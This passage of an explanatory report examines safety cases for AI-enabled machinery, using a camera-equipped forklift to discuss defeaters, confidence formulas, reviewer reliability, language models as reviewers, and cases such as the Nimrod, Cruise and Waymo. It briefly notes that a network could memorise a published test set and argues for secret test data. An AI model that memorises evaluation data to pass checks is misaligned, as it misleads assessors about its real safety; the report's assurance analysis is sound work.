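| Main claim | "Safe" has no limit on missed people and no stated range of light, so no evidence could prove it wrong. |
| Statement 1 | The number of crossings supports a limit of about one miss in 670 encounters, which would allow each truck to miss six people a year. "Detected" might also mean detected too late to stop. |
| Statement 2 | PL d covers random hardware failures, not missed people. |
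| Statement 3 | The network may miss somebody without being uncertain. |
| Statement 4 | The workshop's failure to find a hazard is weak evidence unless the right people attended and knew the warehouse. |
| Missing | Nobody has shown that the truck carries the version of the network that took part in the trials. |

The assessor could find most of these faults by reading the argument, but has to open the test records to find out whether the version is wrong or whether everyone in the trials wore a reflective jacket. The maker could repair the main claim by stating that the system misses no more than one person in 10,000 within four metres, in the light levels of this warehouse. But that claim would need about 30,000 representative encounters without a miss, so 2,000 crossings would be too few to support it.

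### Defeaters

Each fault in the table is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a recording of the truck driving towards a worker it failed to detect. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, if the trials used an older version of the network, they can't show whether the new version is better or worse.

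A useful defeater is specific. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes how reviewers scored defeaters for a safety case from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. One defeater identifies a problem (total reliance on one system to detect beam loss), the claim it affects, and why it matters (that system might fail). The reviewers gave each component 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. For the forklift, "The tests may be incomplete" would score poorly. A more useful defeater would be "Statement 1 relies on trials in daylight, but the night shift works under dim lamps", because it gives the maker a specific problem to answer.

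According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), confidence in a case should depend on the number and severity of the defeaters its authors have considered and then eliminated or mitigated. This rewards authors for looking for flaws, but an author could also list 50 weak objections and answer them all. The assessor should therefore write a list of defeaters before reading the maker's, and look closely at any the maker left out.

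Assessors have few published examples of defeaters to learn from. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search for papers from 2004 to 2024, which often turned up partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters. The search yielded six safety arguments from ten papers, and the paper sorts the defeaters into seven broad categories.

It is also unclear how much searching for defeaters adds to ordinary hazard analysis. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, point out that some published defeaters are system failures, such as a loss of power. A competent hazard analysis should already include those. Defeaters are more useful for raising doubts about the evidence, such as the one about the reflective jackets, which a list of the truck's hazards would not contain.

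### Assurance 2.0

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes three layers of assessment in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases. The assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound, then challenges it with defeaters, and only then considers quantifying the remaining doubt. The safety case's authors must resolve each defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible.

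The method separates two claims that authors often merge. A *measured* claim describes the evidence, such as "the system detected the person in all 2,000 crossings". A *useful* claim is about what that evidence means for safety, such as "the system misses no more than one person in 10,000". Moving from the first to the second may require a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the reasoning to work. In this example, the staged crossings would have to resemble real encounters. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

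To judge how well the evidence *E* supports the useful claim *C*, the assessor can compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)]

A system that misses one person in 10,000, the claimed limit, has an 82% chance of getting through 2,000 independent crossings without a miss. A system that misses one in 1,000 has a 14% chance, so a perfect result is about six times as likely from the better system. But a system that misses one in 5,000, twice the limit, has a 67% chance. A perfect result is only 1.2 times as likely from a system at the limit as from this one, so it hardly helps the assessor tell them apart.

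Some doubts will remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby sort them by risk. Many minor doubts can add up to a serious one. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable where 100 would not be.

Their standard of logical soundness requires that no credible new information should be able to change the verdict. The forklift's maker could never meet this standard for the claim that the camera detects everyone, because one missed worker would refute the claim. A claim about the miss rate has a better chance because it allows for some misses.

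Few practitioners seem to use Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named it as a way of gaining confidence. The paper still applies the method because it is among the most developed for calculating confidence, but leaves open whether the resulting number is worth the effort.

### Putting a number on confidence

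Subjective logic divides an assessor's opinion of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With strong evidence on both sides, belief and disbelief might each be 0.5. A single probability would be 50% in both cases, although the first requires more tests and the second requires an investigation.

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. The assessor supplies probabilities for each variable, and software calculates how evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. The network can show that two tests share a weakness, which a tree of claims does not.

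Simpler formulas combine the confidence in several claims into one figure, but that figure depends heavily on the formula. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the camera detects people in time, 85% confident that the truck then stops, and 80% confident that the truck carries the tested version. Bloomfield and Rushby compare formulas of this kind, and the table applies four of them to these numbers.

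| Relationship between the three claims | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and the doubts may not overlap | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion independently | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

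The forklift protects people only if all three claims are true, so the assessor should use one of the first two rows. The last row applies when three independent kinds of evidence support the same claim. A maker that used it here would reduce the apparent doubt from about 39% to 0.3% without running any more tests.

### When the numbers mislead

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. This doesn't show that the other three are reliable, since two came without a worked example to vary and the third had an unsuitable one.

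One method used a Bayesian network to calculate confidence in a system's safety, based on the argument that its makers had eliminated the hazards on a list. Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% and changed nothing else. The calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%, even though an assessor who entered 0.1% would be almost certain that hazards were missing.

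Another method's ratings depended too much on how the author had divided the hazards. An argument with 21 hazards had very poor evidence for one of them, yet the method rated the support for safety at 0.765 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, the rating fell to 0.079, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed. A maker could therefore raise its rating by splitting well-supported hazards into many small ones.

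A third method used four questions about the people who compiled the hazard list, such as whether they worked independently and whether records of their competence existed. Two incompetent engineers could score very well, because the method gave credit for having records regardless of what they said.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these examples do not affect their own method. An assessor using it would have rejected the case with the doubtful hazard list at the first layer, before calculating anything. If the assessor calculated a confidence anyway, the method's formula would multiply 90% by 0.1% to give 0.09%, which is far more sensible than 86%.

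Bloomfield and Rushby have a weaker answer to the problem that a maker can raise average confidence by splitting hazards. If an assessor is 95% confident in one claim and 50% in another, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the first claim with ten smaller ones at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because confidence in each smaller claim would fall if the maker split one test campaign into ten. That is true of test results, but a maker can split a hazard on paper without weakening its evidence. Weighting the claims by risk solves the problem, since the ten small claims would together count for no more than the original, but somebody has to choose the weights.

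Both sides accept that assessors should not decide whether a system is safe enough from a confidence figure alone. Bloomfield and Rushby use numbers to find weak parts of an argument and to decide where more evidence would be worth gathering. They point out that words can mislead too, as when officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. They also acknowledge that managers of the space shuttle Challenger relied on risk figures that were too low, while engineers had serious doubts about its seals in cold weather.

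A precise figure can easily escape scrutiny. One paper uses a Bayesian network to calculate how often a faulty program would pass its tests, and gets 33.07% from inputs described as "plucked from the air". But its printed table gives a faulty program a 5% chance of passing if the means of judging the results is correct, and a 30% chance if it is not. The combined figure must lie between 5% and 30%, so the software presumably used different inputs from those in the table. This does not undermine the method, but an assessor should recalculate any confidence figure that a maker submits.

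### Do reviewers find the faults?

Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski that tested how consistently people judge arguments. The participants were 31 master's students in three groups, and each group studied a different type of argument step. They rated how strongly the premises supported a conclusion, and later rated some of the same steps again. Their two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points on a five-point scale, depending on the type of step. A student who chose "high" confidence the first time could easily choose a neighbouring rating the second time.

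Experienced assessors might be more consistent than students, and the experiment used only five examples of each type of step. Cyra and Górski also measured accuracy by comparing each student's rating with the result of their own method, which they had calibrated on the same data. The typical gap was between 0.66 and 1.10 points. Neither consistency nor closeness to the method's results shows that the students' ratings were right, since the students and the method could share the same mistake. A better test of a review method would be to plant known faults in a realistic safety case, give the case to professional assessors, and count how many faults they find with and without the method.

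Expert opinion is a poor substitute for such a test. Graydon and Holloway also describe a survey in which 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a new confidence method. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed, but none had shown that they could assess a case more accurately with it.

Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for any method of scoring safety arguments. Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results, different but acceptable arguments for the same system should score about the same, and systems whose arguments score higher should have fewer accidents. The third test will be slow, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

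### An argument that a notified body can check

Locherer and colleagues approach the problem from the other end, by asking makers to write arguments that an assessor can check with limited time and staff. They call this an efficient assurance argument and give it four properties:

- **Assurance-driven development and reusable material.** The maker builds the argument while it develops the product, using tools and methods that engineers already know and have qualified.
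- **Precise claims.** Each safety requirement becomes a measurable property of the model. "Misses no more than one person in 10,000 within four metres" is precise, while "detects people reliably" is not.
- **Models and assumptions that can be validated.** The assessor can understand the model, the task and the surroundings well enough to check what the maker assumed. Locherer and colleagues encourage makers to start with simple models and compact networks.
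- **A rigorous chain of reasoning and evidence.** The assessor can follow each step from the main claim down to the evidence and judge how strong that evidence is.

The assessor should then be able to confirm that the risk is tolerable without retesting the complete system, and to examine claims and evidence in isolation. This would work well for the forklift's brakes. It is harder for the network because whether the training data are good enough depends on the model, an objection Wolny and colleagues raised to AMLAS. Precision is also not enough to show safety. SMIRK's requirements were precise, but nobody had shown that a system meeting them would be safe.

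A network could memorize a published test, as it could with the black cylinder. Locherer and colleagues therefore suggest that the certification authority create its own representative test data and keep them secret. The maker would know the specification but not the images, so it couldn't train the network on them.

Secret test data would considerably improve the forklift's assessment but would be expensive to collect. To support a limit of one miss in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 independent encounters, filmed from the height of the truck's camera. Secret data also become less useful with repeated testing. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing, a maker that submits five versions has about a 23% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. The assessor would have to limit the number of attempts or collect new data, and give the maker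 little detail about which images the network failed on.

The other options are close supervision during development and a list of approved models and methods. An assessor who follows the project can see failed tests that a maker might leave out of the final case. But the assessor may find it harder to reject a design after months of discussing it with the engineers. A list of approved models would save time, but two networks of the same type can behave very differently if they were trained on different images.

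### Who can do the assessing?

Judging even a clear argument takes a competent assessor. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, by Adler and Kläs, reports the results of workshop discussions in the ExamAI project about safety cases for machinery with AI. Safety engineers and data scientists are both in short supply, and people who are strong in both fields are extremely rare. This makes the possible shortage of notified bodies harder to fix, because authorising more organisations does not create more experts.

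The workshop also found no objective criteria for accepting a safety case. Ideally, different auditors would always reach the same verdict, but existing guidance describes how to assess a case without specifying when to accept it. A checklist requires less reasoning, can be quicker and cheaper, and is easier to apply consistently, but two assessors using it can both miss a hazard that isn't on it.

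Trade secrets limit what an assessor can see. A supplier of the forklift's camera system may guarantee the system's miss rate but not reveal the training images or the details of its safety argument. Adler and Kläs call the conflict between trade secrets and safety fundamental, because people with different knowledge find different counterarguments. The Omnibus also removed the access to data and models that the AI Act would have given machinery assessors. Unless the Commission's delegated act restores that access, assessors will have to rely on the maker's cooperation and on their own powers under the Machinery Regulation.

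The maker also chooses the notified body and pays its fee, so a body with a reputation for rejecting weak arguments may lose clients. To limit this pressure, the Machinery Regulation forbids notified bodies to tie assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments, but the body itself still has an interest in keeping its clients. Publishing the reasons for accepting a case would help, because other experts could then see whether the assessor had asked the obvious questions.

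Small firms face the greatest difficulty. Locherer and colleagues expect large companies to recover the cost of qualified tools over many products, while smaller ones may lack the money and staff to set them up. Shared templates and test data would reduce the cost.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models can draft or review a safety case in minutes, which is attractive when experts are scarce. But they can produce fluent text for a weak argument as easily as for a strong one, so good writing is even weaker evidence than before that a case is sound.

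Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models for safety arguments. Seven proposed using the models to write all or part of an argument, and six proposed using them to suggest defeaters. Eight of the 14 studied how well this works, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had demonstrated it. Some tested the models on notation, which the models could have learned from online manuals.

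In a more demanding study, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found. That would help a reviewer who had missed them, but it isn't enough to replace human reviewers. Graydon and Lehman also warn that models may have been trained on the published examples, and that small academic arguments are much simpler than real safety cases.

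Yu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers by having GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash produce 960 reviews of four assurance cases, including safety cases. All four models judged the cases middling, but they hardly agreed on individual ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. This measure can be low when most ratings fall in a narrow range, as they did here, so it may exaggerate the disagreement.

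The quality of the models' reviews was mixed. In a case for a pain-relief pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that nothing supported the claim about preventing an overdose. Gemini found the same gap but also reported one in the claim about underdoses, which did have evidence. This error apparently arose because two claims in the case shared a label. The models also sometimes missed claims that were openly marked as unfinished. They did worst at judging whether the argument contained enough information, partly because they had not received the documents it referred to.

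All four models are now old, and current ones would probably do much better. But a test of current models would still need realistic cases with known faults, and it should measure how well the person and the model perform together. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model's output is a different task from reviewing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people supervise. An assessor might quickly catch a false objection but never notice a fault the model missed.

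Bloomfield expects that engineers who now have to justify using AI will one day have to justify not using it. For the forklift, the assessor could sensibly start by writing a list of defeaters before asking a model for more. Checking a false suggestion would take some time, but a good one might reveal a fault that the assessor had missed. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the use of a model with a cheaper alternative, a checklist of common defeaters for human reviewers.

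## Have safety cases made systems safer?

Researchers have not shown that systems with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar systems without them. The evidence consists mostly of accident inquiries, interviews and the opinions of engineers who use the method. It shows fairly clearly that a bad safety case can hide a danger, but gives weaker support to the claim that a good one helps people find dangers they would otherwise have missed.

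### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry, concluded that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The duct dated from about 1969. Engineers extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

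British military regulations made safety cases compulsory in September 2002, when work on the Nimrod safety case was already under way. That work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work, a Ministry of Defence team completed it, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

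BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that the company nevertheless gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft best had no part in the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed.

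Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But much of that experience predated the permanent refuelling equipment, and the air force had been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s. There had also been a warning in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, when a duct of the same kind burst on another Nimrod.

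### How far the Nimrod counts against safety cases

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Haddon-Cave agrees that military safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people false confidence. Yet he calls the method "invaluable" and recommends keeping it. He wanted shorter documents, written in-house with help from operators and maintenance staff, and a new name, "risk cases", to stop authors from starting with the assumption that the system is safe.

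Haddon-Cave noted in a December 2009 statement that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name, "risk case", did not last; according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the ministry was among the authorities that later reviewed and rejected risk cases.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, since H73 was already on the list and only needed a proper assessment, but it is a judgement about one aircraft. The hot duct had also been there for more than 30 years before the 2002 regulations, and the earlier safety arrangements had not removed the danger. The poor safety case was therefore no better than having none, and may have been worse because it gave the impression that somebody had checked.

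The same faults had appeared on the railways. Lord Cullen, who had investigated Piper Alpha, also led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, where witnesses said that rail companies relied too much on consultants to write their safety cases. A former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Similar findings from two industries are stronger evidence than findings from one, but inquiries examine only systems that have failed, so they leave out systems where a safety case led engineers to remove a hazard in time.

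### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself encourages such failures. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to make that argument are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Without intending to deceive anyone, the forklift's engineers might leave out a trial with a worker on a ladder because they consider it unrealistic.

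In a mailing-list message headed *The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argues that a prescribed process avoids this problem because a maker that must follow fixed steps does not choose what to tell the regulator and cannot leave out unfavourable results.

Her concern about bias is well founded. Haddon-Cave independently described military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. But this evidence doesn't show how often the bias leads to an accident. Hobbs's own experiment instead tested whether the notation influences the structure of the argument.

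Leveson's confidence in prescribed processes is harder to defend. In the talk *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby quotes a requirement from DO-178C, the airliner software guidelines, that each high-level requirement be "accurate, unambiguous, and sufficiently detailed". Deciding whether a requirement is accurate takes judgement, and a reviewer who wants the project to finish on time can be biased too. Prescribed processes do leave developers less room for selection. If a standard listed the scenes in which the forklift had to detect people, the forklift's maker couldn't drop the ladder, as long as the standard's committee had included it.

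### What safety case researchers reply

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) conclude in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak". All three support safety cases and work at the University of York, which developed much of the method, so they had no interest in understating its success. They describe published accounts of big projects that used safety cases, such as the Channel Tunnel, as little more than detailed anecdotes.

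They do not accept criticisms that assume engineers write the safety case only at the end of development, because the method is not supposed to work that way. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. They also point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. Wolny and colleagues similarly reply that many software engineering methods lack good evidence because experiments are laborious and expensive.

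This explains why the evidence is missing but does not replace it. Safety cases cost money that a company could spend on something else. If the forklift's maker pays consultants to write one and therefore can't afford a second sensor, the safety case might make the truck more dangerous.

The main alternative, a prescriptive standard, has a better record in at least one industry. Rushby says that DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, seems to work, since implementation flaws in that software had caused no incidents. But he adds that "we don't really know why", which makes it hard to predict whether the guidelines will work for new kinds of system. The record also covers only whether software does what its requirements specify. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software largely did what its designers had specified, and the specification was dangerous.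 Nobody can write a detailed specification for the forklift's network, so the success of DO-178C is a poor guide to whether a similar standard would work for it.

A direct comparison would require a company to develop the same product twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins doubt that any management would pay for this. They suggest observing real projects and using the results to choose between rival explanations of how safety cases affect engineers' behaviour.

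Their example study would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the usual DO-178C records by counting the safety events caused by software over five years. They consider it plausible that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner but would reduce such events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If so, safety cases should help most with unfamiliar technology, such as the forklift's camera system. This is still a hypothesis, and they did not carry out the study.

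### Reviews for NASA and the offshore record

NASA funded some of the most thorough reviews. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields and surveyed the methods for evaluating them. Their second review, in 2017, examined whether assurance cases work. It collected seven claims about them, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, make responsibilities clearer and offer an efficient route to certification.

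Practitioners were often positive about safety cases, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that the 2017 review relied entirely on interviews and existing literature, which contained very little systematic research. Engineers who have spent years writing safety cases have some reason to favour them. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners believe, but only weak evidence that safety cases affect accident rates.

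Offshore oil might seem to provide a better test, because Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since it introduced safety cases. But such disasters were always rare. British offshore production began in 1967, so Piper Alpha was one disaster of that size in about 21 years. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of none in the 31 years since every installation has needed an accepted safety case would be:

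e^(−31/21) ≈ 0.23

A quiet period this long would therefore not be very surprising even if safety cases had achieved nothing. The earlier rate is also probably too high, because it comes from a period chosen to end with the disaster.

Other changes came around the same time. A 1989 regulation required emergency shutdown valves on offshore pipelines, and HSE took over as regulator in 1991. Oil and gas leaks are common enough to allow a better comparison, but HSE began its present system of collecting leak reports in 1992, so there is no comparable record from before the reform. As Wilkinson found, the quality of a safety case can also differ from that of the installation it describes.

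### When hospital teams wrote safety cases

In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) followed clinical teams at nine British hospital sites between 2011 and 2016 as they wrote safety cases. The teams examined processes such as prescribing medicines and handing patients over between shifts. The researchers conducted 143 interviews and analysed the 13 safety cases the teams produced.

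The work helped the teams find hazards, including some that had been hidden. The median number of hazards was 22 among the 11 safety cases with usable figures. Most participants came to value the approach, though some senior leaders thought it duplicated their existing risk registers.

The teams could not always remove the hazards they found. Many were beyond the control of front-line staff, and some appeared to be beyond the control of the hospital's board. The teams had meant to show that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, but some instead used their safety cases to ask senior leaders for more support. Leaders then had to choose between fixing a possible cause of harm and fixing a problem that had already hurt someone.

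This is better evidence than a general survey of opinion, because the researchers could compare what people said with what those people wrote. The study supports the claim that safety cases reveal hazards, but it did not establish that fewer patients came to harm. The teams had no regulator to satisfy. A regulator might have forced the hospitals to act on more hazards, or encouraged the teams to report fewer.

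### Missing documents in the NHS

A safety case can improve safety only if someone writes it. Suppliers of health software have had to produce safety cases for the NHS in England since 2013, but *Changing the patient safety mindset* (Sujan and Habli, 2023) describes organisational support for this as limited. NHS organisations must also write their own.

Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information requests to find out how many of these safety cases exist. Of the 239 NHS organisations they asked, 204 replied and 178 reported how many digital tools they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product counts once for each organisation that uses it, because each organisation needs its own safety case.

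| Safety documents held | Share of deployments | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's and NHS organisation's | 17.3% | 1,612 of 9,292 |
| Supplier's only | 8.7% | 746 of 8,560 |
| NHS organisation's only | 4.6% | 415 of 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 5,982 of 8,536 |

Some organisations answered only some of the questions, so the totals differ and the shares do not add up to exactly 100%. The organisations reported 5,982 deployments with no safety documents. Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that there are more than 10,000, assuming that organisations with incomplete answers resemble the others.

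Even so, the survey is strong evidence that many organisations disregard the requirement. One explained that it had begun its safety work only in 2022 and decided to cover only new systems and upgrades. Another did not ask for the supplier's document when it bought software, because suppliers "should provide this by default". The number of tools per hospital trust ranged from 3 to 1,115, which suggests that trusts also disagree about what counts as a tool.

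The survey covered digital tools of all kinds and did not report figures for AI. It also did not assess the quality of the documents, which can be barely altered templates or copies from another hospital. The clinical safety officers who prepare them typically receive only 9 to 12 hours of training.

The survey also did not measure harm. A tool without documents may be safe, but years without a reported problem are weak evidence that it is. Errors in one version of QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, went uncorrected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people.

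Researchers cannot fairly compare patient harm between the 13 organisations that had every document and the 16 that had none, because eight of the 13 were integrated care boards, which plan local services and typically use only a few digital tools. A fair comparison would need hospitals of similar size that use similar software.

### Cruise and Waymo

A single accident can show that a particular claim was false, but not whether safety cases work in general. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

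Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car can cause another crash. The software relied on the assumption that the car could correctly identify the kind of collision before it moved. Cruise said it used a safety case but never published it in full, so outsiders can't tell whether the safety case covered a person under the car, or whether an assessor had questioned the assumption.

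In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. It estimated in its recall report that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles, so at those rates it had only a 5% to 39% chance of seeing such a crash. More road testing would probably not have revealed the fault in time, but a hazard analysis could have, if someone had asked what the car should do after hitting a person. The forklift's maker should ask the same question and make sure the truck stays still after a collision until somebody has checked around and beneath it.

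Part of the failure was organisational. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. An argument about the car's software would not have covered the company's conduct, which is a good reason to include it in a safety case.

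Waymo's problem with school buses was less serious, since no injuries were reported. In December 2025 the company recalled the software on about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin had counted 19 such violations since the start of the school year. Five of them happened after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem, which contradicted the claim that the update worked.

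Waymo has published a description of how it builds its safety case but not the complete argument, so the public does not know what it claimed about school buses. Its low crash rate could not have revealed that its cars were passing school buses illegally, because doing so usually does not cause a crash. The school district found the problem by counting violations of that specific rule.

### What AI developers call a safety case

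Companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose AI models have also adopted the term, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York object that most of this work covers only the decision to release a model, with developers arguing that a finished model is safe because their tests found no dangerous behaviour. In established practice, engineers start much earlier, identifying hazards and reducing them through design. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety.

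The three also find faults in individual arguments. One published example places evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect the two. Another framework considers only catastrophes, such as events that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so it's unclear whether the same fault in a model counts as a hazard if it would kill only ten people. Feakins and his co-authors warn that work of this kind could lead to "paper safety", the problem Haddon-Cave identified in the Nimrod.

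AI developers have a partial defence, because nobody can trace most of a large model's behaviour to particular choices in training, whereas an engine designer can often explain which design decision prevents a failure. The safety argument for a large model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model, as it does for the forklift's network. But developers still have to identify hazards early and explain why their tests are sufficient.

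Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection, close to Leveson's. He thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply describes how the method should work, but the Nimrod safety case team had nearly four years to collect such evidence.

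The York critique gives AI developers good reason not to rely on the reputation of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation if they use a different method, but it does not show that the established method would make their models safer. Five years earlier, Habli had acknowledged with Alexander and Hawkins that there is little evidence that the established method makes any system safer.

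## What happens to the case when the model or its surroundings change?

A safety case describes one version of a system in one set of surroundings, so a change to either can make it false. If the forklift's maker retrains the network, trials of the old version no longer show directly how often the camera system misses people. The same is true if the warehouse fits dimmer lamps, even though the software is unchanged. After any change, the maker has to work out which claims the existing evidence still supports and find new evidence for the rest.

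### Which claims break

| Change | Claims that lose support | Claims that usually survive |
|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the network | Detection of people, and any runtime monitor tuned to the old network | Braking |
| The network keeps learning in the warehouse | Detection, and the claim that the truck carries the version the maker tested | Braking |
| A supplier replaces its model with a new version | The same two claims, possibly without the maker knowing | Braking |
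| The workplace changes but the model does not | Detection, and perhaps braking and the list of hazards | The version claim |

After retraining, the maker can easily restore the version claim by testing the new network and recording which trucks carry it. The detection claim takes far more work to restore. The maker must also recheck its monitor, because a monitor trained to predict the old network's mistakes may not predict the new one's.

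If a network learns in use, the version claim becomes permanently false. A hundred trucks would soon carry a hundred different networks, so the maker could no longer add up their hours as if they came from one system. The maker can avoid this by collecting images from the trucks, retraining centrally and releasing a new frozen model.

Changes in the workplace are the easiest to overlook because nothing on the truck changes. The employer might buy dark uniforms, add racks that hide people from view, or hire temporary staff who don't know the truck's routes. A polished floor could lengthen the stopping distance. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) points out that a model's performance can decline in this way while ordinary measures of computer health, such as memory use, stay normal.

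### A better average can hide new failures

Suppose the old network misses 1,000 people in 100,000 test encounters and the retrained one misses 600. The overall miss rate has fallen, but those 600 might include 400 people whom the old network detected. If most of the 400 are standing on ladders, the update has made the truck more dangerous for people who work on ladders.

Researchers call these new errors negative flips. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of visual puzzles solved rose from 24.6% to 27.2%, yet the June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The puzzle results show that a maker can't infer from a higher average that a new version handles everything the old one did. All these figures come from old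 language models, so they can't be used to estimate how often a people detector would regress.

The maker should therefore run both networks on the same scenes and examine every case in which only the new one misses a person. It could refuse to release any network with a negative flip, but that rule would sometimes lead to more deaths. In the example above, the new network detects 800 people whom the old one missed. Releasing it reduces the total risk but shifts some of the remaining risk to people on ladders, and the maker has to justify that in the safety case. The maker could also keep the trucks out of aisles where people use ladders until it has fixed the problem.

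### Do the old hours still count?

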